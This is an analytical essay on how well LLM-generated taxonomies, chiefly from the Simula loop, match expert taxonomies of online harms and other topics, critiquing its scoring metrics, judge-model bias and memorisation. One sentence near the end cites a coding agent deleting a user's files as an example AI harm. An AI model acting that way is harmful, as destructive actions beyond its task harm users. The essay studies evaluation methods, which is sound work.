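Davidson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a taxonomy for each of six topics, once with the Simula loop and once zero-shot. The judge came from the same model family, which may have biased it. The references for the three conceptual topics were the 2020 typology, the 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, and a classification of logical fallacies by Gary Curtis. The other three topics were grounded. The published scores are:

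| Topic | Method | Completeness | Soundness | Novelty | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | Loop | 0.749 | 0.980 | 0.865 | 1.614 |
| | Zero-shot | 0.588 | 0.957 | 0.412 | 1.000 |
| Logical fallacies | Loop | 0.726 | 0.919 | 1.679 | 2.405 |
| | Zero-shot | 0.458 | 0.966 | 0.193 | 0.651 |
| Language model risks | Loop | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.267 | 1.134 |
| | Zero-shot | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.834 |
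| Animal phyla and classes | Loop | 0.458 | 0.926 | – | – |
| | Zero-shot | 0.349 | 0.918 | – | – |
| Chemical elements | Loop | 0.993 | 0.987 | – | – |
| | Zero-shot | 0.775 | 0.864 | – | – |
| Minerals | Loop | 0.762 | 0.340 | – | – |
| | Zero-shot | 0.442 | 0.329 | – | – |

The grounded topics have no novelty scores because Davidson and colleagues assume that a model has nothing legitimate to add to them.

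The loop produced more complete taxonomies than zero-shot on all six topics. Its completeness averaged 0.78 on the conceptual topics, compared with 0.50 for zero-shot, and 0.74 on the grounded topics, compared with 0.52. The gain was 0.40 on language model risks and 0.16 on harmful content, which had the second-smallest gain after the animal taxonomy.

Soundness hardly changed. The zero-shot method and the loop both averaged 0.97 on the conceptual topics, and on logical fallacies the zero-shot tree was sounder. That tree was also much smaller relative to the expert tree, with a total coverage of 0.651 against 2.405 for the loop's tree, and a short list of well-known fallacies is easier to keep free of errors. Logical fallacies also account for much of the loop's high average novelty of 0.94. The average for the other two conceptual topics is 0.57.

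On language model risks, the zero-shot tree scored higher on novelty than the loop's tree. All four completeness and novelty scores for this topic are consistent with an expert tree of 30 good nodes. If the expert tree was that size, the loop matched 26 expert nodes and added eight, while the zero-shot request matched 14 and added 11. A good node that matches no expert node counts as new, so a tree that divides the subject differently from the experts loses completeness and gains novelty. The zero-shot tree's extra novelty could come from such differences as easily as from risks the experts overlooked.

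The grounded topics failed in different ways. The animal trees were mostly sound but missed more than half of the expert nodes. On minerals, the loop found 76% of the expert nodes, but the judge rejected about two-thirds of the loop's own nodes as redundant or bad. Zero-shot did no better, so the problem was not specific to the loop. The reference, Dana's classification, numbers each mineral by class, type, group and species, based on its composition and crystal structure, so a real mineral can easily be put in the wrong place. The scores count duplicate, misplaced and irrelevant nodes together, so they do not show which was most common.

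The mineral result also shows that the critic step can guarantee little. The critic's instructions were to improve soundness, but it passed many nodes that a judge from the same model family then rejected. Unlike the critic, the judge had an expert tree for comparison. Harm categories have fewer definite errors for a judge to find, so a soundness of 0.98 on harmful content is less impressive than the same score would be on minerals.

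The elements were the loop's best topic. If the tree contained 118 elements, 18 groups, the lanthanides and the actinides, it had 138 nodes. Both completeness scores fit that total (137/138 for the loop and 107/138 for zero-shot), so the loop would have missed one node and the zero-shot request 31. A model should do well on this kind of subject because the full list of elements appears in many documents and hardly varies.

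### The harm scores as numbers of categories

The 2020 typology has 17 nodes, counting its four groups and 13 types but not the root or the one named subtype, white supremacist extremism. The zero-shot scores fit this total exactly, since 10/17 is 0.588 and 7/17 is 0.412. Neither would fit 18 nodes. The zero-shot request therefore seems to have matched ten expert nodes, missed seven and added seven. These numbers are an inference from the published ratios, as are the loop's below:

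| | Zero-shot | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert nodes matched | 10 | 12.7 |
| Expert nodes missed | 7 | 4.3 |
| New nodes, by the novelty score | 7 | 14.7 |

The loop missed about four expert nodes. A single comparison should give whole numbers, but the loop's counts are fractional, and a ratio that rounds to 0.749 requires an expert tree with at least 167 good nodes. The score is probably an average over several runs or judgements.

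The loop's advantage on harmful content is thus fewer than three expert nodes and nearly eight new ones. About three-quarters of its lead in total coverage comes from novelty. With 17 expert nodes, each match adds 0.059 to completeness, so a different decision by the judge on one node would change the score by more than a third of the gap between the two methods. The gains on the other five topics make it more believable that the loop is better, but the size of the improvement on harms is uncertain.

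The completeness score also doesn't show which nodes are missing. A synthetic tree that contained all 13 types but sorted them into four quite different groups would score 13/17, or 0.765, and so would a tree with all four groups but only nine of the types. The first tree would serve a red team almost as well as the original, because testers mostly write prompts for specific types, but the second would leave them without prompts for four kinds of harm. Scoring completeness separately for groups and types would distinguish these trees without giving the judge more work.

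### Narrower, split and merged categories

The labels work best when each expert category has one clear counterpart or none. Suppose instead the experts have "Scams" and the only fraud category in the synthetic tree is "romance scams". A strict judge finds no equivalent, so "Scams" counts as missed and "romance scams" counts as new. A lenient judge accepts the match and gives full credit, even though the tree doesn't include phishing or pyramid schemes. Total coverage is the same either way, because the strict judge moves a point from completeness to novelty.

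Other researchers have tried measures with intermediate values. *ReLTEx* (Ghamlouch and Alam, 2026) tests a system that extends existing taxonomies. The researchers hid a fifth of the nodes and checked how many the system recovered. They count exact recoveries, but also report a softer score that accepts a different name if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original's. A fixed threshold would at least treat "romance scams" the same way every time. It would not show whether one category is narrower than the other, since similarity is the same in both directions.

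Their method also grades placement. If the system puts a hidden node under the wrong parent, its score is

2 × depth of the closest shared ancestor / (depth of the chosen parent + depth of the correct parent).

Suppose "romance scams" belongs under "Scams", which is at depth three, counting the root as depth one. Putting it under "Adult Sexual Services", another type in the same group, would score 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67. Putting it under "Insult", which is in a different group, would score 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33. A judge using Simula's labels has to call each placement acceptable or bad.

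Splitting a category causes more trouble. Suppose the synthetic tree has no "Scams" node but does have phishing, romance scams and investment scams. The judge could reasonably label the three nodes in several ways, with different effects on the scores. The table gives their contribution to each score when the expert tree has 17 good nodes:

| Labels for the three nodes | Completeness | Novelty | Sum of the two | Good synthetic nodes / good expert nodes |
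|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlapping | 1/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 3/17 |
| One overlapping, two exclusive | 1/17 | 2/17 | 3/17 | 3/17 |
| All exclusive | 0 | 3/17 | 3/17 | 3/17 |

The last two columns show total coverage under two definitions. Davidson and colleagues define it as the number of good synthetic nodes relative to the number of good expert nodes. They also state that this equals completeness plus novelty, but the two values differ in the first row.

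The general condition is easy to derive. Let G be the number of good expert nodes, E the number of those that overlap, S the number of synthetic nodes that are good and overlapping, and X the number that are good and exclusive. Then:

Coverage by counting nodes = (S + X) / G

Coverage by adding the scores = E/G + X/G = (E + X) / G

Difference = (S − E) / G

The definitions agree only if the two trees have the same number of overlapping nodes, which one-to-one matching guarantees. Without it, they agree only if splits and merges cancel out. A split makes the count larger than the sum, and a merge makes it smaller. If the model had a single node for "hateful and insulting language" and the judge matched it to Identity Attack, Identity Misrepresentation and Insult, that node would contribute 3/17 to the sum and 1/17 to the count.

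The published coverage figures match the sum. On language model risks, for example, the loop's coverage of 1.134 equals 0.867 + 0.267, whereas dividing its 34 good nodes by 30 would give 1.133 when rounded.

The zero-shot harm tree probably did not match the expert tree one to one. If it had, its ten matched nodes and seven new ones would make 17 good nodes, and its soundness would be 17/17 = 1 with no faulty nodes or 17/18 = 0.944 with one. The published figure is 0.957, and the smallest tree that could give this score has 23 nodes, 22 of them good. Subtracting the seven new nodes leaves 15 that overlap with only ten expert nodes, so several expert categories would have more than one counterpart. Counting nodes would then give a coverage of 22/17, or 1.29, instead of 1.000. Averaging over several runs could also explain the 0.957, so this inference is weaker than the match with 17 expert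 nodes. Still, a coverage score of exactly 1.000 does not prove that the zero-shot tree was the same size as the expert one.

*Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies* (Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) pairs completeness and soundness with laconicity and lucidity, two measures that detect splits and merges. The method starts from a set of objects to classify and the terms that describe them. Laconicity is the share of terms that correspond to at most one class, and a low value suggests that the classes are too fine. Lucidity is the share of classes that correspond to at most one term, and a low value suggests that the classes are too coarse.

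Both measures could be used to compare two trees if expert nodes replaced the terms. Splitting "Scams" into three would lower laconicity from 1 to 16/17. The merged node for hateful and insulting language would lower lucidity. Davidson and colleagues cite the 2022 method when they discuss the lack of standard criteria for taxonomies, but they report neither measure.

### Padding a tree with subdivisions

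A model can also raise its scores by dividing categories that it already has. Take the synthetic tree for the online game and add five kinds of threat and five ways to steal an account. All ten are accurate, and none is in the expert tree, so suppose the judge labels them good and exclusive:

| Measure | Original tree | Padded tree |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5/7 = 0.714 | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| Soundness | 8/10 = 0.800 | 18/20 = 0.900 |
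| Novelty | 3/7 = 0.429 | 13/7 = 1.857 |
| Total coverage | 8/7 = 1.143 | 18/7 = 2.571 |

Three scores rose and none fell, even though the tree still lacks stalking and fake item sales and still includes "Slow servers". The rise in soundness is perhaps the most misleading, because the same two faulty nodes are now a smaller share of a larger tree.

Davidson and colleagues accept excess categories, arguing that a large tree is more likely to include edge cases and that users can reduce its depth if it is too detailed. This makes sense for generating data, but it is a weaker reason to value a high novelty score, because cutting off the bottom level removes the useful discoveries there along with the trivial subdivisions. On logical fallacies, the loop added 1.679 new nodes for every expert node, but readers cannot tell from this score alone how many were new fallacies and how many were varieties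 of familiar ones.

Padding also occurs in practice. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, compared two automated methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, with eight taxonomies that software engineering researchers had built by hand. Their main recall measure gives credit for similar category names and ignores extra categories, so they also report the relative size of the trees and a similarity score based on how many edits would turn one tree into the other. The results for the deepest of the eight, a four-level taxonomy of quantum software issues with 69 leaves, show why recall alone is not enough. The figures are averages over five models:

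| Measure | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of human categories | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Size relative to the human tree | 3.34 | 0.90 |
| Structural similarity (higher is closer) | 18.2 | 28.5 |

TnT-LLM found nearly everything but used more than three times as many nodes as the human tree, even though its instructions specified that tree's number of levels and leaves.

The extra nodes had a drawback, because models often disagreed about where material belonged. When three models independently sorted the original material into the categories, Krippendorff's alpha at the deepest level was 0.372 for TnT-LLM, 0.469 for CLIMB and 0.429 for the human taxonomy. Across all eight datasets, agreement was higher for trees that resembled the human ones in structure, but it was not significantly related to recall. The annotators were models and the subject was software, so the exact figures may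 not carry over to harms. The disagreement probably does, since human annotators often disagree about hateful posts even with far fewer categories.

Kaplan and colleagues divide novelty by the size of the synthetic tree, which keeps the score from growing without limit, and call the result innovation. For the game example, innovation would be 3/10 before padding and 13/20 afterwards. Padding still raises the score because a subdivision counts as a new class. In their example, a taxonomy of mugs gains two new classes when "plastic" is split into two types of plastic.

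They also propose a more practical test, which is to sort the same objects with both taxonomies and compare how many distinct groups result. In their example, a new taxonomy of uncertainties in software design separated 28 cases from a contact-tracing app into 21 groups, while the best earlier one produced eight. In a test of harm taxonomies, a subdivision that never contained a real post would not add to the count. Neither would a category for a realistic danger that had yet to occur, so the sample of posts would have to be broad.

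*Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) takes a related approach and weights each node in its novelty score by how many review labels the node covers. Five subdivisions that share the same labels would therefore score little higher than the single category they replaced.

Uneven detail is a separate fault, and some evaluations score it directly. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) has a judge model rate whether the children of each node form a coherent set at the same level of detail. Simula's loop can write a plan before each new level to keep the detail even, but none of its four measures tests whether the plan works. *TaxoAlign* (2025) has a judge score the whole synthetic tree from 1 to 5 for similarity to the reference in meaning and structure. A badly padded tree would probably score lower, but the score wouldn't show which branch to fix.

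### Grave and minor omissions

All four measures weight every node equally. Leaving out child sexual abuse material lowers a synthetic tree's completeness by 1/17, and so does leaving out insults. In their typology, Banko and colleagues treat the first as always severe and the second as never severe, but the score doesn't include severity.

A weighted score could use it. They class six of the 13 types as severe in every case: doxing, identity attacks, eating disorder promotion, extremism, adult sexual services and child sexual abuse material. Four others are severe only in some cases: sexual aggression, threats of violence, self-harm and misinformation. That leaves insults, identity misrepresentation, which they rank below identity attacks, and scams, for which they give no severity rule. Suppose the always-severe types count three points each, the sometimes-severe types two, and the rest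 one, for a total of 29. The weights are arbitrary, but they separate two trees that plain completeness treats as equal:

| Types missing from the tree | Plain completeness (types only) | Weighted completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, identity misrepresentation, scams, misinformation | 9/13 = 0.69 | 24/29 = 0.83 |
| Child sexual abuse material, extremism, doxing, eating disorder promotion | 9/13 = 0.69 | 17/29 = 0.59 |

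Weighting by frequency, as in the app-review study, could have the opposite effect. It discourages padding, but it may also give almost no credit for the rarest and most serious categories, because insults are far more common than plans for a terrorist attack. When severity varies within a category, as it does for threats of violence, a single severity weight will be wrong for some of the posts.

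## What agreement with an expert taxonomy shows

People mostly want a model to write taxonomies for subjects that no expert has mapped, such as the harms of a companion chatbot for teenagers. There is then no expert tree to score the result against, so confidence in it has to come from comparisons on other subjects. The argument runs roughly as follows. The Simula loop matched about 75% of the 2020 typology, and the judge accepted 98% of the loop's nodes. A tree that the loop writes for the companion chatbot should therefore be about as good. For this to follow, four premises have to hold:

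1. The expert tree is a fair sample of the harms that occur.
2. The judge model labelled the nodes correctly.
3. The model worked out the categories and did not recall them from the published typology.
4. A tree that matches the experts' category names is about as useful as the experts' tree.

Each premise has a weakness, and the weakness in the last is the hardest to fix. Most of the objections don't undermine the more modest claim that the loop produces better trees than a zero-shot request, because they apply to both kinds of tree.

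### The typology as a sample of harms

Completeness is the share of all harms that the model would find. The 17 nodes of the 2020 typology stand in for all harms, which is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample, a match rate of 75% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 89%.

Banko and two colleagues at the same company chose the harms on this list rather than sampling them at random, and they say they set out to cover the "most common" types of abuse. A model's training data probably covers common harms more than rare ones, so its match rate on this list is likely to overstate how well it finds harms in general. Suppose it finds 75% of common harms but only 30% of rare ones. For a product with equal numbers of each, it would find 52.5% of the harms.

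The typology's three authors drew on the policies of six platforms, a human rights treaty and guidance from health organisations, so their list is broader than their number suggests. The loop also matched 73% of the logical fallacies and 87% of the language model risks in references that other people wrote, which makes its 75% on harmful content seem less likely to be a fluke. But its results on the three grounded topics ranged from 46% to 99%, so performance depends heavily on the subject, and a new one could be hard.

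The narrowness of the list distorts the novelty score more. By the earlier estimate, the loop added about 15 good nodes with no equivalent among the 17. Many of these could be harms that the experts had already named one level down. Under their 13 types, Banko and colleagues list 73 specific forms of content, not counting the separate list for white supremacist extremism. These include sextortion under Sexual Aggression, grooming under Child Sexual Abuse Material, human trafficking under Adult Sexual Services, and phishing and pyramid schemes under Scams. If the judge was given only the names in the tree, it would have counted a synthetic node called "sextortion" as new.

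The choice of level can change the scores drastically. Adding the 73 forms as a third level would give the expert tree 90 nodes. If each of the loop's new nodes matched a different one of them, and nothing else changed, the scores would become:

Completeness = (12.7 + 14.7) / 90 = 0.30

Novelty = 0 / 90 = 0

This is an extreme case, and the loop should not be penalized for omitting details it was not instructed to list. Still, the same synthetic tree could score 0.75 or 0.30 on completeness, depending on how much of the experts' document counts as their taxonomy.

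Other expert lists contain categories that the 2020 tree lacks. The Integrity Institute list has 47 harms. Hosseini Moghaddam (2025) classifies online abuse by its context, target, intensity, directness and theme, so a synthetic node for indirect abuse would match a category there but none of the 17 nodes. The policy paper *Digital harms* lists deepfakes, image-based abuse, doxing and scams, and argues that governments and platforms still need a shared international taxonomy.

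The typology already covers deepfakes, even though they look like a harm that arose after 2020. It includes sexual fakes under Sexual Aggression and deceptively edited video under Misinformation. Showing that a category is new therefore requires reading the definitions in several lists as well as the headings. A stricter novelty score would pool those lists and count only the nodes that appear in none of them. Until someone computes that score, a novelty of 0.865 is best read as measuring how far the loop's tree departs from one set of headings.

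### Self-preference in the judge

Davidson and colleagues used models from the Gemini family both to write the trees and to judge them, and they report no human check of the judge's labels. They acknowledge that models are known to prefer text written by models. They reply that they asked the judge whether nodes in the two trees meant roughly the same thing and whether a node was appropriate in its context, not which it preferred.

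The reply is more convincing for matching than for grading. Deciding whether "publishing private details" means the same as "Doxing" involves little taste, but soundness and novelty both depend on whether a node is "appropriate", which is a judgment of quality. If five of the loop's new nodes were really duplicates or misplaced, novelty would fall from 0.865 to 0.57, while completeness would stay the same.

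Recent research suggests that narrow questions do not remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. Their measure compares how lenient a judge is with itself and with others:

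Self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On the coding tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares small numbers of errors. On the instruction-following tests, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these differences were significant. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favoured models from their own family.

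The study did not include Gemini. The closest models it tested were Google's open models Gemma 12B and 27B, whose ratios were between 0.97 and 1.10 on all three benchmarks. The smaller Gemma 4B reached 1.54 on code. A Gemini judge may therefore be only slightly biased, but results from Google's other models are weak evidence for that, and the wording of the question is not enough to prevent bias.

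Hiding who wrote each tree would probably not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model acting as a judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Answers from other models in the judge's family gained about as much. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour a familiar style even when they don't know its source. However, ranking answers requires a preference, so the study is less relevant to Simula than the yes-or-no tests are.

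For taxonomies in particular, there is a small comparison between human and model judges. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTaxo*, had two models sort factual claims from social media into taxonomies on three subjects: COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and cybersecurity. Three people and GPT-4 then rated the trees from 1 to 5 for clarity, hierarchy, separation between topics and completeness. Averaged over the subjects and criteria, the scores were:

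| Model that wrote the trees | Human score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 4.13 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.38 | 4.30 |

People rated GPT-4o mini's trees 0.25 points higher than Zephyr's, and GPT-4 rated them 0.86 points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may apply stricter criteria or may have more in common with GPT-4o mini. Stricter criteria alone should have lowered GPT-4's scores for both models, but its scores for GPT-4o mini's trees were close to people's. The human raters may also have overlooked faults in Zephyr's trees.

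In the Simula comparison, the counterpart of Zephyr's tree is the experts' tree. A judge that was harsh towards it could have raised the completeness score, because expert nodes that the judge rejects drop out of the denominator. If the judge had rejected two expert nodes that the loop missed, completeness would have risen from 12.7/17 (0.75) to 12.7/15 (0.85). The judge does not seem to have rejected any expert nodes, because the zero-shot scores fit an expert tree with all 17.

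However, Nakashima and colleagues compared each model judge's scores with those of the other judges and found no significant sign that the judges favoured their own taxonomies. They also compared the judges with two human raters on 11 taxonomies of coding errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people agreed with each other at 0.588. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them at 0.711 and 0.677, more closely than they agreed with each other. Llama 4 Maverick's agreement with them was slightly below zero, and Mistral Large 3's was below 0.2. Because models differ this much, researchers have to check which ones are good judges of taxonomies.

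A bad judge can also be too strict, which would make a synthetic taxonomy look worse than it is. Ghamlouch and Alam hid 52 nodes from a taxonomy of environmental terms and compared several filters for proposed new nodes. The system recovered 18 of the hidden nodes with a trained classifier as the filter, but only eight with a small Llama model as the judge, because the model rejected many valid proposals.

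The comparison between the loop and the zero-shot request is more reliable than either score alone because Gemini wrote both trees. But it could still favor the loop, since only the loop's nodes had already passed a Gemini critic. If Gemini models tend to favor the same categories, the critic would have selected nodes that the judge also favors. To address this, two or three people could relabel the nodes, and the researchers could publish how closely those labels agree with the judge's. This would be a small job for the harm trees because there are only 17 expert nodes to match.

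### Memory of published taxonomies

Banko and colleagues published their typology in November 2020 and put a copy on GitLab. Gemini 2.5 Flash may well have been trained on it. If so, the 75% match could partly reflect memorization, and the model would do worse on a subject with no expert taxonomy.

Recall is a concern only if the model is remembering the experts' finished taxonomy. A model that sorts what it has read in platform policies, news reports and court cases into categories is doing much the same work as the experts did.

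The animal taxonomy seems to count against that worry, because it is also public and the loop still recovered only 45.8% of the phyla and classes. Ghamlouch and Alam found something similar in their test with hidden nodes, which used two public taxonomies. Given five guesses for each parent, four small open models recovered 29% to 44% of the hidden environmental terms under their exact names, and 11% to 23% of the hidden categories in Schema.org, a large vocabulary for describing web pages.

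But the animal result is weak evidence of whether Gemini remembered the typology. The animal list is much longer and full of names that few documents mention, such as those of obscure marine worms. By contrast, 99% of the chemical elements were recovered. The typology has only 17 everyday terms, such as "Insult" and "Scams", which are easier to reproduce than the animal names.

The model evidently didn't recite the expert typology when asked for a taxonomy of harmful content, since a recital would have matched every node and the zero-shot request matched only about ten. The loop used the same model with the same memory and matched nearly 13. Its extra matches may have come from reasoning, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

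That doesn't follow, as the results for the elements show. The loop raised completeness there from 0.775 to 0.993, but the model surely knew the missing elements already and listed more of them when it had more attempts, rather than deducing them. Repeated proposals can help a model recall more of a list it partly remembers, just as they can help it produce more original ideas, so both explanations predict that the loop will beat a zero-shot request.

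A simple test for recall is to check whether the synthetic tree repeats the experts' unusual choices. "Identity Misrepresentation" is an unusual name for stereotypes and microaggressions, and few people would independently group eating disorder promotion with self-harm under "Self-Inflicted Harm" and misinformation with terrorism under "Ideological Harm". A tree that repeated several of these choices would suggest that the model remembered the expert taxonomy. Different names and groups would be evidence against this, although the critic step could also have reworded what the model remembered.

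The best test uses a taxonomy that the model cannot have read. Nakashima and colleagues partly met this condition by choosing software engineering papers from January 2024 to October 2025, though they concede that some could still have been in the training data. Their methods recovered most of the human categories. However, the models received the original bug reports, code and discussions, whereas Simula can start from only a short description. The result therefore shows that models can sort material into categories like those of experts.

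For harms, researchers could use a taxonomy published after the model's training data ends. Hosseini Moghaddam's, from April 2025, would suit a model with an earlier cutoff, and an unpublished expert taxonomy would suit any model. A lower score on the new taxonomy could mean that the model remembered the older ones, or only that the new one is harder to match. Comparing a model trained before the new taxonomy's publication with one trained after it would help distinguish these explanations. If the newer model outscored the older one by much more on that taxonomy than on earlier ones, memory would be the likely reason.

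### Matching names and sorting posts

Even if the expert list is representative, the judge is accurate and the model reproduced nothing from memory, a high score would mean only that the two taxonomies have categories with similar meanings. Much of the value of the 2020 typology is in its criteria and exceptions, which the four Simula measures do not cover.

Banko and colleagues' Threat of Violence type includes posts that urge another user to commit suicide. Their Self-Harm type is mainly for people who may hurt themselves and need help, though it also covers promoting or assisting self-harm. A moderator with a bare synthetic tree would quite likely file a post urging suicide under "self-harm". The judge could correctly match "self-harm" with Self-Harm and "violent threats" with Threat of Violence, and moderators using the two trees would probably still send the post to different teams.

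Many similar details in the experts' definitions have no effect on completeness. Their Insult type excludes insults aimed at celebrities who are not in the conversation. Their Misinformation type includes fabricated product reviews, which a synthetic tree might put under fraud. Their Threat of Violence type excludes hyperbole, so "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" should not count as a threat.

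A model could also write criteria, using one more call per node to produce a definition, some exceptions and a rule for severity. The criteria might be quite good, but they would need their own evaluation, because two definitions can agree on every typical case and still differ on the cases that moderators argue about.

How much the boundaries of a category matter depends on what the taxonomy is used for. Davidson and colleagues designed their trees to spread synthetic data across a subject, and a name may be enough for that. A generator given the node "lottery scams" can write a plausible lottery scam without a definition of the category's boundaries. But when people label posts or enforce rules, most of the work is deciding which borderline cases belong in a category. Davidson and colleagues also say it is unclear whether synthetic or real taxonomies are better suited to particular applications.

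The closest thing to a direct test is the finding by Nakashima and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that agreement among annotators went with a taxonomy's structure and not with its recall of human categories. They also tested other properties of the taxonomies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one:

| Property of the taxonomy | Correlation with agreement | Statistically significant? |
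|---|---|---|
| Similar structure to the human taxonomy | 0.461 | Yes |
| Little overlap between categories | 0.313 | Yes |
| Even detail across branches | 0.292 | Yes |
| Consistent terminology | 0.279 | Yes |
| Unambiguous categories | 0.275 | Yes |
| Recall of human category names | 0.189 | No |
| Broad coverage of the subject | −0.090 | No |

Consistent use was more strongly correlated with clear boundaries than with recall of names, the measure most like completeness. These correlations don't prove that rewriting a harm taxonomy would make moderators agree, but they make it risky to infer from a high completeness score that people could apply the taxonomy consistently.

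### Other ways to check a taxonomy

The correlations come from a broader evaluation by Nakashima and colleagues, which covers quality, alignment with a human taxonomy, reliability and cost. They used it to compare TnT-LLM and CLIMB, the two automated methods introduced earlier, with eight human taxonomies. TnT-LLM relies on repeated model calls, while CLIMB first groups similar material by its embeddings and then has a model name the groups. The ranges below cover the averages for five different models:

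| Measure | Human taxonomies | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with human (1–5 scale) | – | +0.018 | −0.969 |
| Recall of human categories | – | 0.874–0.898 | 0.770–0.854 |
| Agreement at the deepest level (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.585 | 0.567–0.647 | 0.489–0.586 |
| Share of categories in use at the deepest level | 0.947 | 0.859–0.934 | 0.947–0.981 |
| Cost per taxonomy | – | $1.09–$27.34 | $0.13–$0.96 |
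| Time per taxonomy | – | 32 minutes–2.4 hours | 2–8 minutes |

The quality score is the average of 12 ratings from three model judges. Unlike the labels from Simula's judge, separate ratings show what kind of fault a tree has. CLIMB's main weakness was overlapping categories, especially when the right category depended on technical inference rather than the words in the material.

The reliability test goes further because annotators use the taxonomy to label items. One item in the study was an error message from a failed attempt to connect to a software server. All three annotators chose "Timeout Issues" when using the human taxonomy and "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors" when using TnT-LLM's. With CLIMB's taxonomy, they split between "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness". A judge that looks only at the tree might accept both of those names as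 sensible.

The human taxonomies' average alpha of 0.585 is below 0.667, the usual minimum for reliable data, as is every figure for the automated methods. Agreement with an expert taxonomy is less impressive if annotators struggle to apply the expert taxonomy too.

The share of categories in use can reveal padding, but it would also penalize a category that covers a rare danger absent from the sample. Nakashima and colleagues also generated one taxonomy five times with each model and method. Recall differed by 0.03 to 0.16 between the best and worst runs, so a single run can be misleading. The Simula paper gives no such range for its taxonomy scores.

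The clearest advantage of automation is the time it saves. Researchers in one of the original studies spent 328 person-hours on two taxonomies of coding errors. TnT-LLM generated its versions in about 2.3 hours of computing time, and CLIMB in about five and a half minutes. The comparison somewhat favors the automated methods because their times do not include sorting the material into the finished categories.

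Zhang and colleagues checked their taxonomies against real content more directly. They took 50 factual claims on each subject and asked people to rate how accurately each claim's most specific topic described it. On COVID-19 vaccines, people rated GPT-4o mini's tree above Zephyr's on all four criteria for the tree itself, but they rated its topics as less accurate descriptions of the claims people had posted (3.8, against 4.3 for Zephyr's). A comparison between two trees could not have revealed this.

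Their reviewers also had to explain their scores, and in doing so they pointed out fixable faults. A taxonomy about COVID-19 vaccines listed "Vaccine Mandates" and "COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates" as separate topics. "Lawsuits" was too vague, and one topic was "not mentioned in the given post".

Ghamlouch and Alam had three people review nodes that language models had added to existing taxonomies. The reviewers saw each new node with its parent and siblings, and judged whether it belonged there, had the right level of detail and didn't repeat anything. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.695, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By majority vote, 86% to 100% of the nodes passed each test, depending on the model and the taxonomy. In the same samples, the models had recovered only 8% to 40% of the hidden expert nodes by their exact names.

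The two results are compatible because a model can add many sensible categories and still miss most of the ones that experts chose, just as Simula's animal tree was 93% sound and 46% complete. This kind of review is clearly better than a judge model for assessing novelty, because people from outside the model's family decide whether the new nodes belong. It doesn't help assess completeness, because reviewers who see only the added nodes aren't prompted to think of missing ones.

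The reviewers rejected "overfishing" under marine pollution because it is a separate environmental problem, and "TattooStudio" because the taxonomy already had "TattooParlor". The classifier had accepted both with high confidence.

Human review becomes impractical for very large trees. The reviewers saw a sample of nodes from a single round of additions. When Ghamlouch and Alam let the system keep expanding its own additions, the Schema.org taxonomy grew from 912 nodes to 38,603, and they had language models evaluate that tree instead.

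## Categories drawn from model knowledge, experts and user reports

A harm taxonomy can draw its categories from what a language model learned in training, from what experts derive from law, policy and research, or from people's reports of what happened to them.

A model's training text includes statutes, platform rules, news and forum posts on more subjects than any panel of experts could study, and the model can draft a taxonomy for a product with little effort before anyone has used the product. Experts can name harms that have not happened yet, or that are too spread out for any one person to notice, and they know which categories carry legal duties. User reports are the best source for harms that nobody planned for, because people often describe these in detail within days.

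### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test of user reports, uses Reddit posts to build a taxonomy of harms caused by AI systems, such as a coding agent deleting someone's files. Harmful online content is a different subject, so the study neither confirms nor corrects Simula's scores on the 2020 typology. But it shows how categories drawn from users differ from those drawn from experts.

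The researchers first labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write a filtering prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They ran the prompt on a sample from all active subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, and chose the 1,000 with the highest share of posts about AI harms. After refining the prompt on another 310 hand-labelled posts, they applied it to 5.7 million posts from those forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 as describing AI harms and wrote a short summary of each. The taxonomy then took three steps:

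1. The model extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks". This produced 1.6 million concepts.
2. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, combining duplicates and different wordings of the same idea, until 43,000 remained.
3. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind them and gave the model the top 20,000 in a single prompt. It sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subnodes, and defined each subnode by its cause, its effect on users and its boundary with neighbouring ones.

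The computing for the whole project cost about $3,515. Two researchers checked samples of the work independently and then settled their disagreements:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts about AI harms | 100 posts | 84% accuracy, 70% precision, 97% recall |
| Coding details, such as who was affected | 94 posts | 86% of codes correct |
| Summarising posts | 100 summaries | 93% factual, 96% complete |
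| Assigning posts to the finished taxonomy | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89% of labels correct |

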